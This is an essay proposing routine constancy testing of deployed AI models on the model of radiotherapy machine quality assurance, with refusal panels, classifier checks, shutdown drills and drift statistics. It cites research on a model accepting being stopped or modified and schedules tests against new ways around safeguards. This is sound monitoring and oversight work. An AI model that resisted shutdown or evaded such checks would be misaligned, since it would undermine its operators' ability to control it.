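# Routine constancy testing of deployed AI models on the pattern of radiotherapy machine quality assurance

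## What radiotherapy machine checks are, and what would be checked in a deployed AI model

Constancy testing means measuring the same few quantities on a machine at regular intervals and comparing each reading with the value staff recorded when the machine entered service. Hospitals do this every treatment day on the machines that deliver radiotherapy. AI developers test a general-purpose model for dangerous behavior before they release it, but the results describe the model at the time of testing and don't show whether it would still pass a month after release.

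*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) lists ways a model can change after it has been tested. Providers update models under unchanged names. Businesses fine-tune them, training them further on specialized material. Training pipelines also train a model on its own filtered outputs, which changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Any of these changes can alter behavior far from the task that motivated it. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who put ChatGPT-5 through long conversations twice, two months apart, and found that the proportions of harmful and helpful behavior had flipped, though the model's name had stayed the same. A change that a provider makes to a system's behavior without public disclosure is called a silent update.

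Radiotherapy departments have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Their machines can injure patients if the settings drift, and the departments have a written routine for dealing with this.

### The machine and its baseline

A linear accelerator, or linac, produces the radiation beam in most external radiotherapy. It speeds up electrons and, for most treatments, drives them into a metal target, which gives off x-rays. Movable metal jaws and leaves shape the beam to the tumor. Nobody can see or feel the dose, so a fault in the beam may go unnoticed until someone measures it or, weeks later, the patient shows its effects.

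Thwaites, Mijnheer and Mills, in *Quality Assurance of External Beam Radiotherapy*, derive the need for accuracy from dose-response curves. The chances of controlling a tumor and of injuring healthy tissue both rise with dose, in some cases so steeply that a small shortfall can let tumors survive and a small excess can cause complications. In 1976 the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements reviewed the data on tumor control and concluded that the delivered dose should be within 5% of the prescription. This widely used figure is inexact because the commission did not state a confidence level. Physicists generally read it as 1.5 or 2 standard deviations, and Thwaites and colleagues consider 7% at 95% confidence more realistic for complicated treatments. Clinicians can detect a 10% dose error in normal practice.

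The 5% covers the whole chain from planning to delivery, so each step has to be more accurate than that. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so two steps at 5% each give √(5² + 5²), or about 7%. By the same rule, a chain of six equal steps stays within 5% only if each stays within about 2%, which is also the tolerance for the monthly check of beam output in current American guidance. The limits on a linac are therefore based, with some rounding, on patient outcomes. Nobody has a comparable curve relating a model's refusal rate to harm in the world, so a tolerance for a model would have to be based on weaker evidence.

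When a hospital buys a linac, the supplier must first show, through acceptance testing, that it meets the specification in the contract. The hospital's medical physicist, the qualified specialist responsible for the machine's quality assurance, then commissions it by measuring the beam over the full range of clinical use. Many of these measurements use a phantom, often a tank of water, in place of the patient. The results form the baseline. The *Task Group 142 report* (Klein, Hanley et al., 2009) points out that many baseline values go straight into the software that plans treatments, so a machine that has drifted from them can affect the plan of every patient it treats. Machines drift when parts age or fail, something knocks the equipment, or an engineer replaces a magnet.

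A constancy test is a quick, repeatable check that a quantity has not moved from its baseline. The tolerance is the largest change from baseline that the department allows before someone must act. Klein and colleagues warn against reading a tolerance as distance from the manufacturer's specification. They give the example of a beam whose left-right symmetry drifts from +3% to −3%. Both readings passed under the earlier guidance, although the shape of the beam had changed by 6%. A pass mark for a model has the same weakness. If the release standard is to refuse 90% of harmful requests, a model whose refusal rate falls from 99% to 91% still passes, although it now complies with nine times as many of them.

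### From Task Group 40 to Task Group 100

The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), a professional society, issues its guidance through numbered task groups. In 1994, Task Group 40 published a table of tests, each with a frequency and a tolerance. By 2009, linacs had acquired leaf collimators, built-in imaging and techniques that vary the beam's intensity across the tumor, so Klein and colleagues expanded the table. Their tolerances depend on the machine's use and are tighter for stereotactic treatment, which concentrates a high dose in a small volume. They state that the tables are guidelines for the physicist to adapt, not regulations. The *AAPM Task Group 198 Report* (Hanley, Dresser and colleagues, 2021) added procedures for each test, estimates of the time and staff it takes, and sample forms.

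The AAPM originally asked Task Group 100 to update the 1994 report, according to Halvorsen (2019) in *Focus on clinical workflows*. But after looking at radiotherapy as it stood around 2005, the group's members came to think that the larger risk might lie in the work around the machine, where information passes between many people. In *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM*, Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016) therefore set out a method for each clinic to rank the ways its own process can fail. They accept that fixed lists work for the machines themselves. Manufacturers build only a few designs of linac, so one list of checks suits most of them, but clinics organize their work so differently that each needs its own analysis.

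Klein and colleagues recommended their 2009 tables only until methods such as Task Group 100's superseded them, which has not happened. Hanley and colleagues were still writing instructions for the 2009 tests five years after the risk-based report appeared. *AAPM TG report 330* (2025), which covers linac checks with the machine's own imager, combines test guidance with examples of risk analysis. *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* describes the risk-based approach as a complement to the 2009 tables.

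Thousands of businesses may use the same snapshot (one fixed, named version) of a general-purpose model, and a common list of checks could serve them all. But the systems they build around it differ at least as much as clinics do.

### The layers of a deployed system

Users never meet the weights alone. They meet a deployed system: the weights together with everything else that shapes the answers.

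| Layer | What it does | How it can change after release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the input into an output | The provider substitutes a new snapshot, trains the model further, or stores the numbers at lower precision to save money |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of the user's text | The provider or a business customer rewrites it |
| Safety classifiers | Screen requests and answers, usually as separate models | The provider retrains them or moves the threshold for blocking |
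| Routing | Sends each request to one of several models | The provider changes the rules |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code or read documents | A tool gets a new version, or the documents change |
| Reasoning setting | Controls how long the model works before it answers | The operator shortens or disables reasoning to cut cost and delay |
| Serving software | Runs the model and sets how much chance enters its choice of words | Engineers install a new version or move to other chips |

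A test result depends on the whole stack, including the reasoning setting and the prompt. Kaplan treats the reasoning setting as part of what is being measured, because a model retrained on harmful advice could look almost unchanged with reasoning on and clearly altered with it off. Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT a set of paired comparisons under two differently framed prompts, and 3 of 36 answers flipped. Superficial changes of style or language flipped none.

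A baseline for a model would therefore need both the scores and a record of the configuration that produced them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through tools, recommends that testers record the versions of the tools and the environment for each run, and keep the settings and prompts of any AI model that grades the answers. For linacs, Thwaites and colleagues call for additional tests after any significant repair or adjustment, and a new system prompt or classifier is an adjustment in that sense. A hospital generally knows when an engineer has opened the machine. Harada, however, used the ordinary consumer interface, which showed no stable identifier beyond the product name, so a customer in that position could not tell from the name whether anything had been replaced.

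### Three questions for a recurring test

A recurring test might be used to find out whether a system has changed, whether it has become worse, or whether it was safe to begin with. Each question needs different evidence, and a constancy test provides evidence only for the first two.

The easiest check is whether the model has changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) presents the problem in its standard statistical form. The reading at time t, Z<sub>t</sub>, follows a baseline distribution F₀ until some unknown time κ, and a different distribution F₁ afterwards. A good monitoring rule raises the alarm soon after κ and rarely before it. The reading does not have to measure safety. Chauvin and colleagues (2026), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token (a word or piece of a word) and record the probabilities that the model assigned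 to the candidates. Averages of these probabilities reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The alarm does not show whether the change made the model more dangerous, safer, or neither.

To call a change a deterioration, the tester needs a measure that defines which results are worse. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler et al., 2026) uses accuracy on benchmarks. Its test can attribute a drop of 0.3% to real degradation, and it does not flag optimizations that provably leave the output unchanged. Safety is harder to score. One of Kaplan's question sets tests whether a model accepts being stopped or modified by its operator. Only unconditional acceptance counts as a good answer, and conditional acceptance counts against the model. Kaplan acknowledges that such categories are a matter of judgment.

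Too much or too little dose from a linac harms the patient, so any sizable departure from a correct baseline is bad and the tolerance can be the same in both directions. A rise in a model's refusal rate is harder to interpret, because the provider may have fixed a weakness or the model may have begun to refuse harmless requests. A schedule for models would have to track responses to both harmful and harmless requests, and it would need a rule for adopting a new baseline after an improvement.

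A constancy test assumes that the baseline is correct. The full tests before release have to establish whether the system was safe to begin with. Thwaites and colleagues reproduce examples from an International Atomic Energy Agency review of radiotherapy accidents, 58 cases in all. Three began with a wrongly calibrated cobalt source (cobalt units are an older type of treatment machine) and two with errors in commissioning planning software. If the physicist takes the baseline from a miscalibrated beam, every patient can get the wrong dose even though every later morning check passes. Only three of the 58 came from a malfunction of the accelerator, a mechanical failure or a fault in the control software, while fifteen came from errors in calculating dose or exposure time. The small number of machine faults may partly reflect how well departments check their machines, but the list does show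 that checking the machine alone can miss many harmful errors.

Likewise, if nobody thought to test a model for dangerous requests before release, it could help with them from the first day and still match its baseline perfectly for a year.

### Who has proposed this for AI

The fullest proposal for applying this routine to AI concerns medical software. In *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024) want hospitals to treat AI tools much as they treat imaging equipment, with an acceptance test, a recorded baseline, ongoing monitoring, and re-validation after any workflow change that could affect the output. Checks might run daily, monthly or twice a year, and more often where the risk is higher. Vendors would supply reference datasets and tolerance limits. The proposal draws partly on American mammography law, under which facilities compare their readings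 with biopsy results every year. The commentary also introduced AAPM Task Group 416, which is to produce best practices for the quality assurance of medical AI tools.

Mahmood and colleagues base their argument on cases in which tools performed worse in a hospital than their developers had reported, including a widely used sepsis predictor. They do not report a trial of the schedule itself. Their example, software that outlines organs on scans, is easier to test than a chatbot because an expert can draw the same outline and compare. They are mainly concerned with drift caused by changes in patients, scanners and protocols, while the software often stays fixed. A general-purpose model is itself likely to change, and the hospital or business that depends on it may be unable to control when.

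Radiotherapy specialists have extended the idea to language models in their own clinics. *An Introduction to Natural Language Processing Techniques and Framework for Clinical Implementation* (2023) contains a plan for commissioning a model and then testing it periodically on a stable reference dataset, ideally a subset of the commissioning data. Physicists choose the annual tests for a linac in a similar way. *Integrating natural language processing into radiation oncology* (Khanmohammadi, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2025) also includes quality assurance in its framework for assessing such models before clinical use.

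Harada comes closest to proposing such checks for a general-purpose product. Harada suggests storing a fixed panel of questions and rerunning it at intervals or after a vendor's update, as laboratories run control samples and imaging departments use phantoms. On March 25, 2026, Harada asked ChatGPT 5.4 in 190 trials which of two things was harder, with marshmallow and steel as the ends of the scale and words such as "justice" and "death" among the items. ChatGPT chose the same item each time in all 64 repeated pairs, which shows that a chatbot can give consistent answers to such a panel. Because the trials took place in a single session, they don't show whether the panel can detect drift. It is also far from clear that a change in how hard the model rates "death" would accompany a change in how it answers a suicidal patient. Harada presents the panel as a template that health systems could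 fill with more clinical items.

A short search of the web, preprint servers and PubMed, but not forums or news, found no proposal to apply radiotherapy machine quality assurance as such to general-purpose models. Parts of it exist under other names. *AI drift detection*, on the public scoreboard aistupidlevel.info, compares 25 models with their own recent results, and on November 8, 2026 none was below its baseline. A recent baseline is a weaker reference than a linac's because a slow decline can lower the baseline too.

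Kaplan draws on measurement science more broadly, starting with how a laboratory checks a scale before trusting it. The laboratory checks the scale against itself and against known weights, and states the smallest difference it can resolve. For a model, the checks begin with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to show how much apparent change is noise. Kaplan tried the method on two small open models and caused the drift deliberately by fine-tuning them, so its performance on a provider's unannounced updates is still unknown.

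## How the daily, monthly and annual checks work, and a matching schedule for a model

A radiotherapy department does not have time to repeat all the commissioning measurements on a linac every morning. The Task Group 142 report by Klein and colleagues therefore divides the tests into daily, monthly and annual sets, with a few weekly ones, intended to balance cost and effort against accuracy.

The daily tests cover the safety devices in the treatment room and the quantities that most directly affect how much dose the patient gets and where it goes. The therapist who warms up the machine in the morning usually runs them, using sturdy equipment such as a plastic cube with a radiation detector inside. A physicist trains the therapist and writes down in advance what to do if a reading falls outside its limit, so the therapist does not have to judge how serious the fault is.

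Monthly tests take more skill and cover things less likely to change within a month, such as the shape of the beam. A physicist runs or directly supervises them. Once a year, the physicist repeats a selection of the acceptance and commissioning tests with equipment of the same quality. These can reveal changes the quicker tests missed, and the physicist uses the results to confirm or update the reference values.

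How often to run a test also depends on how much harm an error could do. Klein and colleagues consider an annual check of the imaging dose sufficient on most machines. If imaging contributes a tenth of the prescribed dose, a 20% change in the imaging dose changes the total by only 2%.

They also want the monthly check to do more than repeat the daily one, because if the physicist uses the same detector as the therapist, a fault in it will affect both records in the same way. *Output trends, characteristics, and measurements of three megavoltage radiotherapy linear accelerators* (Hossain, 2014) compared three and a half years of morning readings with the monthly measurements that physicists made with calibrated detectors. The raw morning readings varied by slightly more than 4% in either direction. After Hossain rescaled them to match the monthly measurements, they stayed within 3%, so part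 of the apparent change had come from the morning devices.

Testing a model also requires a measuring device, often another AI model that grades the answers. If someone updates the grader, the score can change even when the answers haven't. A monthly check should use a different grader, or people, and should also have the usual grader regrade some stored answers from the baseline. If those answers now get different grades, the usual grader has drifted.

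### X-ray output at each tier

Output is the dose that a linac delivers per monitor unit, the unit operators use to set the length of an exposure. At Hossain's hospital, physicists calibrate each beam so that one monitor unit gives 1 centigray (a unit of absorbed dose) under standard conditions. If the output is 3% too high, a setting of 200 monitor units gives the patient 206 centigray instead of 200.

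Each morning the therapist fires a fixed number of monitor units at a detector and compares the reading with that detector's baseline. Klein and colleagues allow a difference of 3%. Each month the physicist repeats the measurement with better equipment, and the limit is 2%. Once a year the physicist measures the absolute dose with a detector whose calibration traces back to the US national standard, and the result must be within 1%. *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.b* (Krauss, Balik and colleagues, 2023), a list of minimum tests for linacs, kept all three limits.

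The daily test has the loosest limit because its equipment is the least exact. In Hossain's data, the morning readings of even the steadiest beams had a standard deviation of 1%, though some of that variation was real drift. If the readings followed a normal curve, about one in three would fall outside the annual limit of 1%, and about one in 370 would fall outside the daily limit of 3%. A department that applied the annual limit every morning would often investigate noise.

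The daily and monthly tests compare the machine with its own past performance, while the annual calibration compares it with an outside standard. Krauss and colleagues also require an independent check of that calibration, for instance by an outside physicist with separately calibrated equipment. The newly calibrated beam then provides new baselines for the morning and monthly devices. AI has no national standard for safe behavior, so the nearest equivalent would be a yearly test by outside evaluators who bring their own questions.

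The 2023 guideline by Krauss and colleagues also changed the reference for the annual beam measurements. Earlier guidance compared them with the commissioning data, but the new guideline compares them with the doses calculated by the planning software, because doctors approve treatments based on those calculations. The software may already differ from the commissioning data by 2%, and further drift could bring the total error to 3% or 4%, leaving little of the 5% allowed for the whole treatment. By the same reasoning, a provider should compare a deployed model's results with the safety results it published, since customers relied on those, as well as with its internal baseline.

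For beam symmetry, Klein and colleagues had to change the form of the test, because the old limit let through a drift from +3% to −3%. The monthly test now takes readings at several points away from the beam's center and compares each with the baseline at the same point:

(1/N) × Σ |T<sub>L</sub> − B<sub>L</sub>| / B<sub>L</sub> × 100% ≤ tolerance

T<sub>L</sub> is the new reading at point L and B<sub>L</sub> is the baseline reading, each divided by the reading at the center. N is the number of points, and the tolerance is 1%. Suppose the left side reads 1.015 at baseline and the right side 0.985, and the two values later swap. Each side has changed by about 3%, so the average is 3% and the beam fails. The bars around the difference make every change positive. Without them, the rise on one side would cancel the fall on the other, and the average would be close to zero.

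Changes in a model's scores can cancel out in the same way. If a model starts to answer more requests about weapons and fewer about fraud, its overall refusal rate may not change. A tester should therefore compare each category of request with its own baseline and average the sizes of the changes.

### Tighter limits and pass-or-fail checks

Stereotactic treatment takes few sessions, usually one to five for a target in the brain. It needs greater accuracy because the target is small and the dose falls off rapidly outside it (Cirino, Benedict and colleagues, 2025, *AAPM‐RSS Medical Physics Practice Guideline 9.b*). *Potential Clinical Significance of Overall Targeting Accuracy and Motion Management* describes a beam 4 cm wide whose dose drops from 80% to 20% of its full value within 5 mm. A 5 mm aiming error could give an organ next to the target four times the intended maximum dose from some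 beams.

The limits on position are therefore tighter for these machines. According to Oncology Medical Physics' *TG-142*, a transcription of the Task Group 142 tables, the daily limit on the lasers that line up the patient falls from 2 mm on a basic machine to 1 mm on a stereotactic one, and the monthly limit on couch position falls from 2 mm and 1° to 1 mm and 0.5°. But the daily, monthly and annual output limits stay at 3%, 2% and 1%, and Cirino and colleagues keep them too. This is probably because a 3% error in output changes the dose by 3% whatever the target's size, while the harm from a 5 mm error in aim depends heavily on what lies 5 mm from the target.

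How an AI system is used should likewise determine which of its limits are tight. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed AI systems by their costs and risks, distinguishes several settings. Users of a research assistant can often check its answers, so a moderate failure rate may be acceptable. A system that acts for customers needs a very low limit on irreversible actions. A shop that lets a model issue refunds would therefore tighten its limit on unauthorized refunds but could leave its limit on clumsy wording unchanged.

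Some checks have no numerical limit. Of the eleven daily tests Klein and colleagues list for a stereotactic machine, five produce a measurement and six are pass-or-fail. One of the six checks the door interlock, which switches off the beam if someone opens the treatment room. Measuring the beam does not test the interlock, and because staff rarely open the door during treatment, a broken interlock could go unnoticed for months unless someone tests it.

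Krauss and colleagues keep the door test daily and require an annual test of emergency features such as the emergency-off buttons. They warn that the manufacturer's built-in test programs often leave out the door interlock, so the physicist must add that test. Similarly, a business that builds on someone else's model has to test the filters and permissions it has added, because the provider's tests do not cover them.

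A model's safety classifier and its shutdown path (the people, permissions and commands that take the model out of service) suit a pass-or-fail check because each has a defined correct response. The tester can send a request that the classifier must block and order a test copy of the service to stop. The test request should take the same route as a customer's request, because a classifier that works in isolation may not be connected to the live service.

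A refusal is less clear-cut, because chance affects a model's choice of words and a model may refuse one wording of a request but answer another. A daily refusal check should use only requests that are plainly forbidden and that the model refused every time at baseline. Even then, a pass shows only that the refusal mechanism still works for those requests.

### What happens when a reading is out of range

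Klein and colleagues describe three levels of response and leave each hospital to set the exact thresholds.

Inspection is the mildest response. If a reading suddenly departs from its usual value but remains within tolerance, the staff tell the physicist and treatments continue. The cause may be harmless, such as a new person setting up the detector, or it may be the start of a fault. The threshold for inspection depends on the machine's record of normal readings, so no committee can set it in advance.

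Scheduled action means investigating or repairing the machine within one to two working days while treatment continues. It applies when a reading slightly exceeds the tolerance, or when several readings in a row come close to it. A serious dose error or a failed safety interlock requires an immediate stop. The stop may cover only the faulty function, so the hospital might withdraw one beam and keep using the others.

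At Hossain's hospital, for example, treatment goes ahead if the morning output is within 3% of baseline. If the output differs by 3% to 5%, treatment may continue, but a physicist verifies the output as soon as possible. If it differs by more than 5%, treatment stops until someone recalibrates the machine.

The delay of one or two days is acceptable partly because most patients receive their dose over many sessions. If the output is 4% too high for two sessions out of thirty, the total dose rises by less than 0.3%. A patient treated in a single session gets the full 4% excess.

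A model's worst failures cannot be averaged out in this way. If it gives one user working instructions for a weapon, a thousand correct refusals the next day do not undo the harm. Two working days may be a reasonable time to investigate a rise in refusals of harmless requests, but it is too long to leave a model running once it has begun to answer dangerous ones. The operator could still limit the stop to the part at fault by disabling one tool or returning to the previous snapshot, if someone on duty has the authority to do so.

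### An illustrative schedule for a model

The schedule below is an illustration, and all its numbers are assumptions. It is for a hypothetical provider that serves one general-purpose model to the public. At baseline, the model refuses 95% of the harmful requests in the test set and 5% of the harmless ones.

| Test | Frequency | Who runs it | Tolerance | Action if outside tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
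| Refusal check: 20 plainly forbidden requests that the model always refused at baseline | Daily and after every change | Automated job; duty operator reads the result | 20 refusals out of 20 | Repeat at once; after a second failure, withdraw the affected route |
| Classifier check: requests that the filter must block | Daily and after every change | Automated job; duty operator reads the result | Filter blocks all of them | Stop the affected service until the filter works |
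| Configuration check: snapshot, system prompt, classifiers, routing, tools and software against the record | Daily | Automated job | No unexplained difference | Run the after-change tests the same day |
| Short panel: 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests | Daily | Automated job; duty operator reads the result | Refusal rate within 5 points of baseline on each set | Run the long panel; restrict the service at once if the new answers are dangerous |
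| Long panel: 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests, each set in ten categories | Monthly | Safety evaluator, with a different grader | Within 2 points overall and 5 points in each category | Find the cause within two working days; restrict any dangerous category at once |
| Expert reading of 100 answers on high-stakes subjects | Monthly | Specialists in those subjects | No new serious error | Restrict the subject until a correction passes |
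| New attacks: recently reported ways around safeguards | Monthly | Safety evaluator | No reliable way to obtain dangerous help | Block the attack or restrict the service |
| Shutdown drill | Monthly on a test copy, yearly on the live service | Duty engineer, with an evaluator present | All traffic stops within the set time | Repair at once and keep a second way of stopping the service ready |
| Selected pre-release tests: 10,000 of the original questions, plus new unpublished ones | Yearly and with every new snapshot | Evaluators from outside the operating team | Within 1 point of baseline on the original questions; no new dangerous ability | Withhold or restrict the model |
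| After-change tests: short panel, tests of the changed part, and complete sample tasks | Before a change reaches all users | Release engineer; safety evaluator approves | A person has reviewed and accepted every changed outcome | Hold or reverse the change |

The tolerances shrink from 5 points to 2 and then to 1 because the panels grow. Klein and colleagues recommend that twice the standard deviation of repeated measurements be smaller than the tolerance. With a refusal rate of 95% and independent answers, twice the standard deviation is about 3 points for 200 requests, 1 point for 2,000 and 0.4 points for 10,000. All three panels therefore meet the recommendation, but a fuller calculation is needed to find the smallest change each can reliably detect.

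The panel sizes limit the noise, but they don't show that a 5-point change is safe. Without a dose-response curve, a provider would have to decide how many more harmful answers to risk for each subject. It might tolerate five more in a hundred about picking locks, but not even one more about making a pathogen.

Under the 2023 linac guideline, a clinic without a detector for the whole beam can measure one off-center point each morning, on a different side each day, so that it covers every side within the week. A short daily panel could similarly keep a fixed core of questions and rotate the rest through different languages and types of harm. The guideline also forbids a clinic to use any beam it has not checked that day, and suggests retiring beams it seldom uses. Many AI services switch to a backup model at busy times. If the daily panel never reaches that model, the provider should add it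 to the checks or stop using it.

### Which tests need a calendar

A linac's output drifts even when nobody adjusts the machine. Hossain found that output would have risen by 2% to 4% a year if physicists had not corrected it. *Long‐term experience of MPC across multiple TrueBeam linacs* reports a rise of 3% to 4% a year on eight machines over their first three years. Hossain links the rise to the monitor chamber, the detector inside the linac that measures the dose and turns off the beam. These chambers also wear out. *The lifetime of a linac monitor unit ion chamber* reports that the first replacement came after an average of 1,731 days, or about 4.75 years.

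A monthly check is frequent enough to catch drift at these rates. At 2% to 4% a year, output takes three to six months to drift by 1%, the point at which Hossain's colleagues adjust it, and they did need to adjust it about that often. The daily check is mainly for sudden faults, because a fault that began just after a monthly check could otherwise affect every treatment for a month.

Physicists test radiotherapy machines on a schedule mainly because the machines wear out, but a model's weights do not. If the weights, prompt, software and other settings stay the same, the model's answers still vary by chance, but the odds of each answer do not change with age. Most changes in a deployed model come from events, such as the release of a snapshot or an edit to the system prompt. Testing after each event finds a fault sooner than waiting for the next scheduled test, and often before the fault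 reaches users.

Radiotherapy already combines the two approaches. Klein and colleagues call for an end-to-end test whenever the planning, record-keeping or delivery software changes. In such a test, staff send a sample treatment plan through the whole system and measure the dose at the end. Krauss and colleagues ask the physicist to list the tests that each type of repair requires. After an engineer replaces the monitor chamber, the physicist may need to remeasure both output and beam shape, while a smaller repair may need only a quick check of output. Krauss and colleagues also cite a US incident-reporting system in which 30% of quality assurance incidents involved updates and upgrades. That share depends on what clinics chose to report, but it suggests that deliberate changes are a large source of trouble even for machines that also wear out.

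A provider could draw up a similar list. A new snapshot can alter any behavior, so it needs the long panel and a selection of the pre-release tests. After a change to a classifier, the tester should send both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, because a stricter filter may block legitimate users. A routing change needs the short panel on every route. If engineers move the model to new chips or store its weights at lower precision, the tester can start with a comparison of token probabilities such as Chauvin and colleagues', which takes little compute. Each list should include both complete tasks and separate tests of the parts. Krauss and colleagues point out for linacs that errors in different parts of a process can hide one another in the final result, so complete tasks alone could miss them.

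Event-driven testing works only if the tester knows that an event has happened. Business customers often don't know because nobody tells them, so they need to test on a fixed schedule. The provider may also be unaware of an unintended fault. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic report on bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4, including routing errors in up to 16% of requests. Heavy traffic can also change a system's behavior. Abbas and colleagues note that a system close to its capacity may shorten the text it gives the model or switch off a component that verifies answers. Some daily tests should therefore run at the busiest hour.

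The surroundings of a fixed model change as well. The documents it searches go out of date, and users discover new ways around its safeguards. A constancy test with old questions will not reveal a new attack, because the model answers those questions as before. The schedule therefore includes a monthly test of new attacks, although this is not strictly a constancy test. Shutdown drills also need fixed dates, because passwords can expire and the last person who knows the procedure can leave without a software release to prompt a drill.

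The interval between tests should depend on how much harm could occur within it. If an unannounced change is equally likely at any time and the next test detects it, the change goes undetected for half the interval on average. Suppose a change makes a service answer 100 dangerous requests a day that it used to refuse. On average, it would answer about 50 before a daily test detected the change, and about 1,500 before a monthly test did. Automated checks cost little, so there is a strong case for running them daily. Expert reading costs more, so a monthly or event-driven schedule is easier to justify.

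Klein and colleagues let a hospital run a test less often if it has a substantial record of past results, a sound statistical argument and an analysis of the worst that could happen. The same rule would suit a model. A provider with a year of uneventful daily results on a pinned snapshot (one it has committed not to change) could reasonably run some of the panels less often. It has much less reason to run the classifier check less often, because a year of passes does not show that the filter will work after the next server fault.

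### Comparing a system before and after an update

Abbas and colleagues propose a simple statistic for the tests that follow an update. Give the same requests to the old version, t, and the new one, t+1, and record the type of outcome each time: the system answers, declines, passes the request to a person or authorizes an action. The drift is the share of requests for which the outcome differs:

D<sub>t,t+1</sub> = Pr<sub>x∼𝒟</sub>[g<sub>t</sub>(x) ≠ g<sub>t+1</sub>(x)]

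Here x is a request from 𝒟, the mix of requests the system receives in use, and g<sub>t</sub>(x) is the outcome version t chooses. In practice the tester estimates the probability from a fixed set of test requests. Abbas and colleagues also recommend a fresh set for each update, to cover situations that the fixed set does not.

Suppose the set contains 1,000 requests and the old version refuses 400. The new version answers 20 of those 400 and refuses 20 that the old version answered. The refusal rate is still 40%, but D is 40/1,000, or 4%. Like the revised test of beam symmetry, D counts changes in both directions, so they do not cancel.

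A value of D above zero may reflect an improvement or a failure. The update may have corrected 40 mistakes, or it may have made 20 dangerous requests succeed. The statistic identifies the 40 requests to read, but a person has to decide whether the new outcomes are better. The after-change test in the schedule therefore sets no maximum for D and requires someone to review every changed outcome.

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic D misses changes in an answer's content. If both versions answer a question about a medicine, D counts the outcome as unchanged even if the new answer gives ten times the correct dose. They recommend also scoring the answers for correctness. In the illustrative schedule, the expert reading provides some of this scoring, but only for 100 answers a month.

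The formula has other limits. It weights requests by how common they are, so rare dangers barely change D. If one request in 10,000 concerns a weapon, and the new version answers all of these requests where the old one refused them, D rises by only 0.01 percentage points. A tester should calculate D separately for each severe type of harm. The formula also compares neighboring versions, so small changes can add up. After ten updates with a D of 1% each, as many as 10% of outcomes could differ from the original baseline, so the tester should compare each new version with that baseline too. Finally, if a system's answers vary by chance, two runs of the same version will show some drift, which the tester needs to measure with a null test. The paper is a conceptual proposal and does not report values of D for a real system.

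Chishti and colleagues propose a way for businesses that build on a provider's model to decide whether to accept an update. Each business writes down what the model must do, groups its tests by type of risk, and refuses the update if any group scores below its threshold, even if the average is good. In their example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, every structured data file must have the correct format, and no code may violate the security rules.

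The researchers tried the method on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Password and database functions stayed fairly stable across models. The structured data changed more: one model wrapped its output in extra information, and another wrote JavaScript when the task required Python. An average over all prompts could have hidden this pattern. But the trial was small, and the researchers collected the answers by hand and chose their thresholds by intuition.

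Their method also depends on being able to refuse an update. A business that uses a pinned snapshot can test the next one and keep the old one if the new one fails. When a provider changes the model behind an unchanged name, the business can only find out afterwards. Chishti and colleagues may have seen this happen. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day, and the next day the model's code failed a test for safe encoding. They suspect an unannounced change in the provider's systems, but with so few runs and no version number, chance could explain the failure equally well.

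## Establishing that the model tested is the model being served

A medical physicist can read the serial number on a linac to confirm that it is the machine the department commissioned. A business that uses a general-purpose model usually reaches it over the internet, by sending text and the name of a model to the provider and receiving an answer. If today's answers differ from the baseline, the model may have drifted, or the answers may come from a different model.

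### What a model's name refers to

Businesses connect their software to a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to the provider's computers. Some of the model names an API accepts refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model, while others are aliases that the provider can point at a newer snapshot at any time. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026 records that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models in that family. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A business that recorded a baseline under that name and repeated the test a year later would have compared two different models.

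The form of a model's name does not show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a fixed name. Pinning a snapshot still fixes only part of the deployed system, because Anthropic may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks each word. It names such updates as the most likely cause if a customer notices different behavior. Anthropic calls the resulting differences minor, but a new classifier could easily affect a safety test more than a small change in the weights would.

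A model served under one name can also run on different hardware. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, under strict standards meant to keep the versions equivalent. In 2025, a bug in the software that prepares models for Google's chips affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The bug presumably did not affect requests processed on the other chips. A hospital with three linacs checks all three, but a customer cannot choose which chips process its requests. At best, it can send many probes at different times of day.

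Many models are also available from companies other than their developer, called inference hosts. A baseline recorded at one host does not apply to the same model at another, because the configuration may differ. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI states that it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same weights. Availability can also differ between hosts. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon kept it listed until September 10.

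### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether an outsider could connect the model that answers a request to the model in the provider's published safety evaluation. They scored nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions, using only public documents and ordinary API access. The questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. They applied four further questions to seven inference hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

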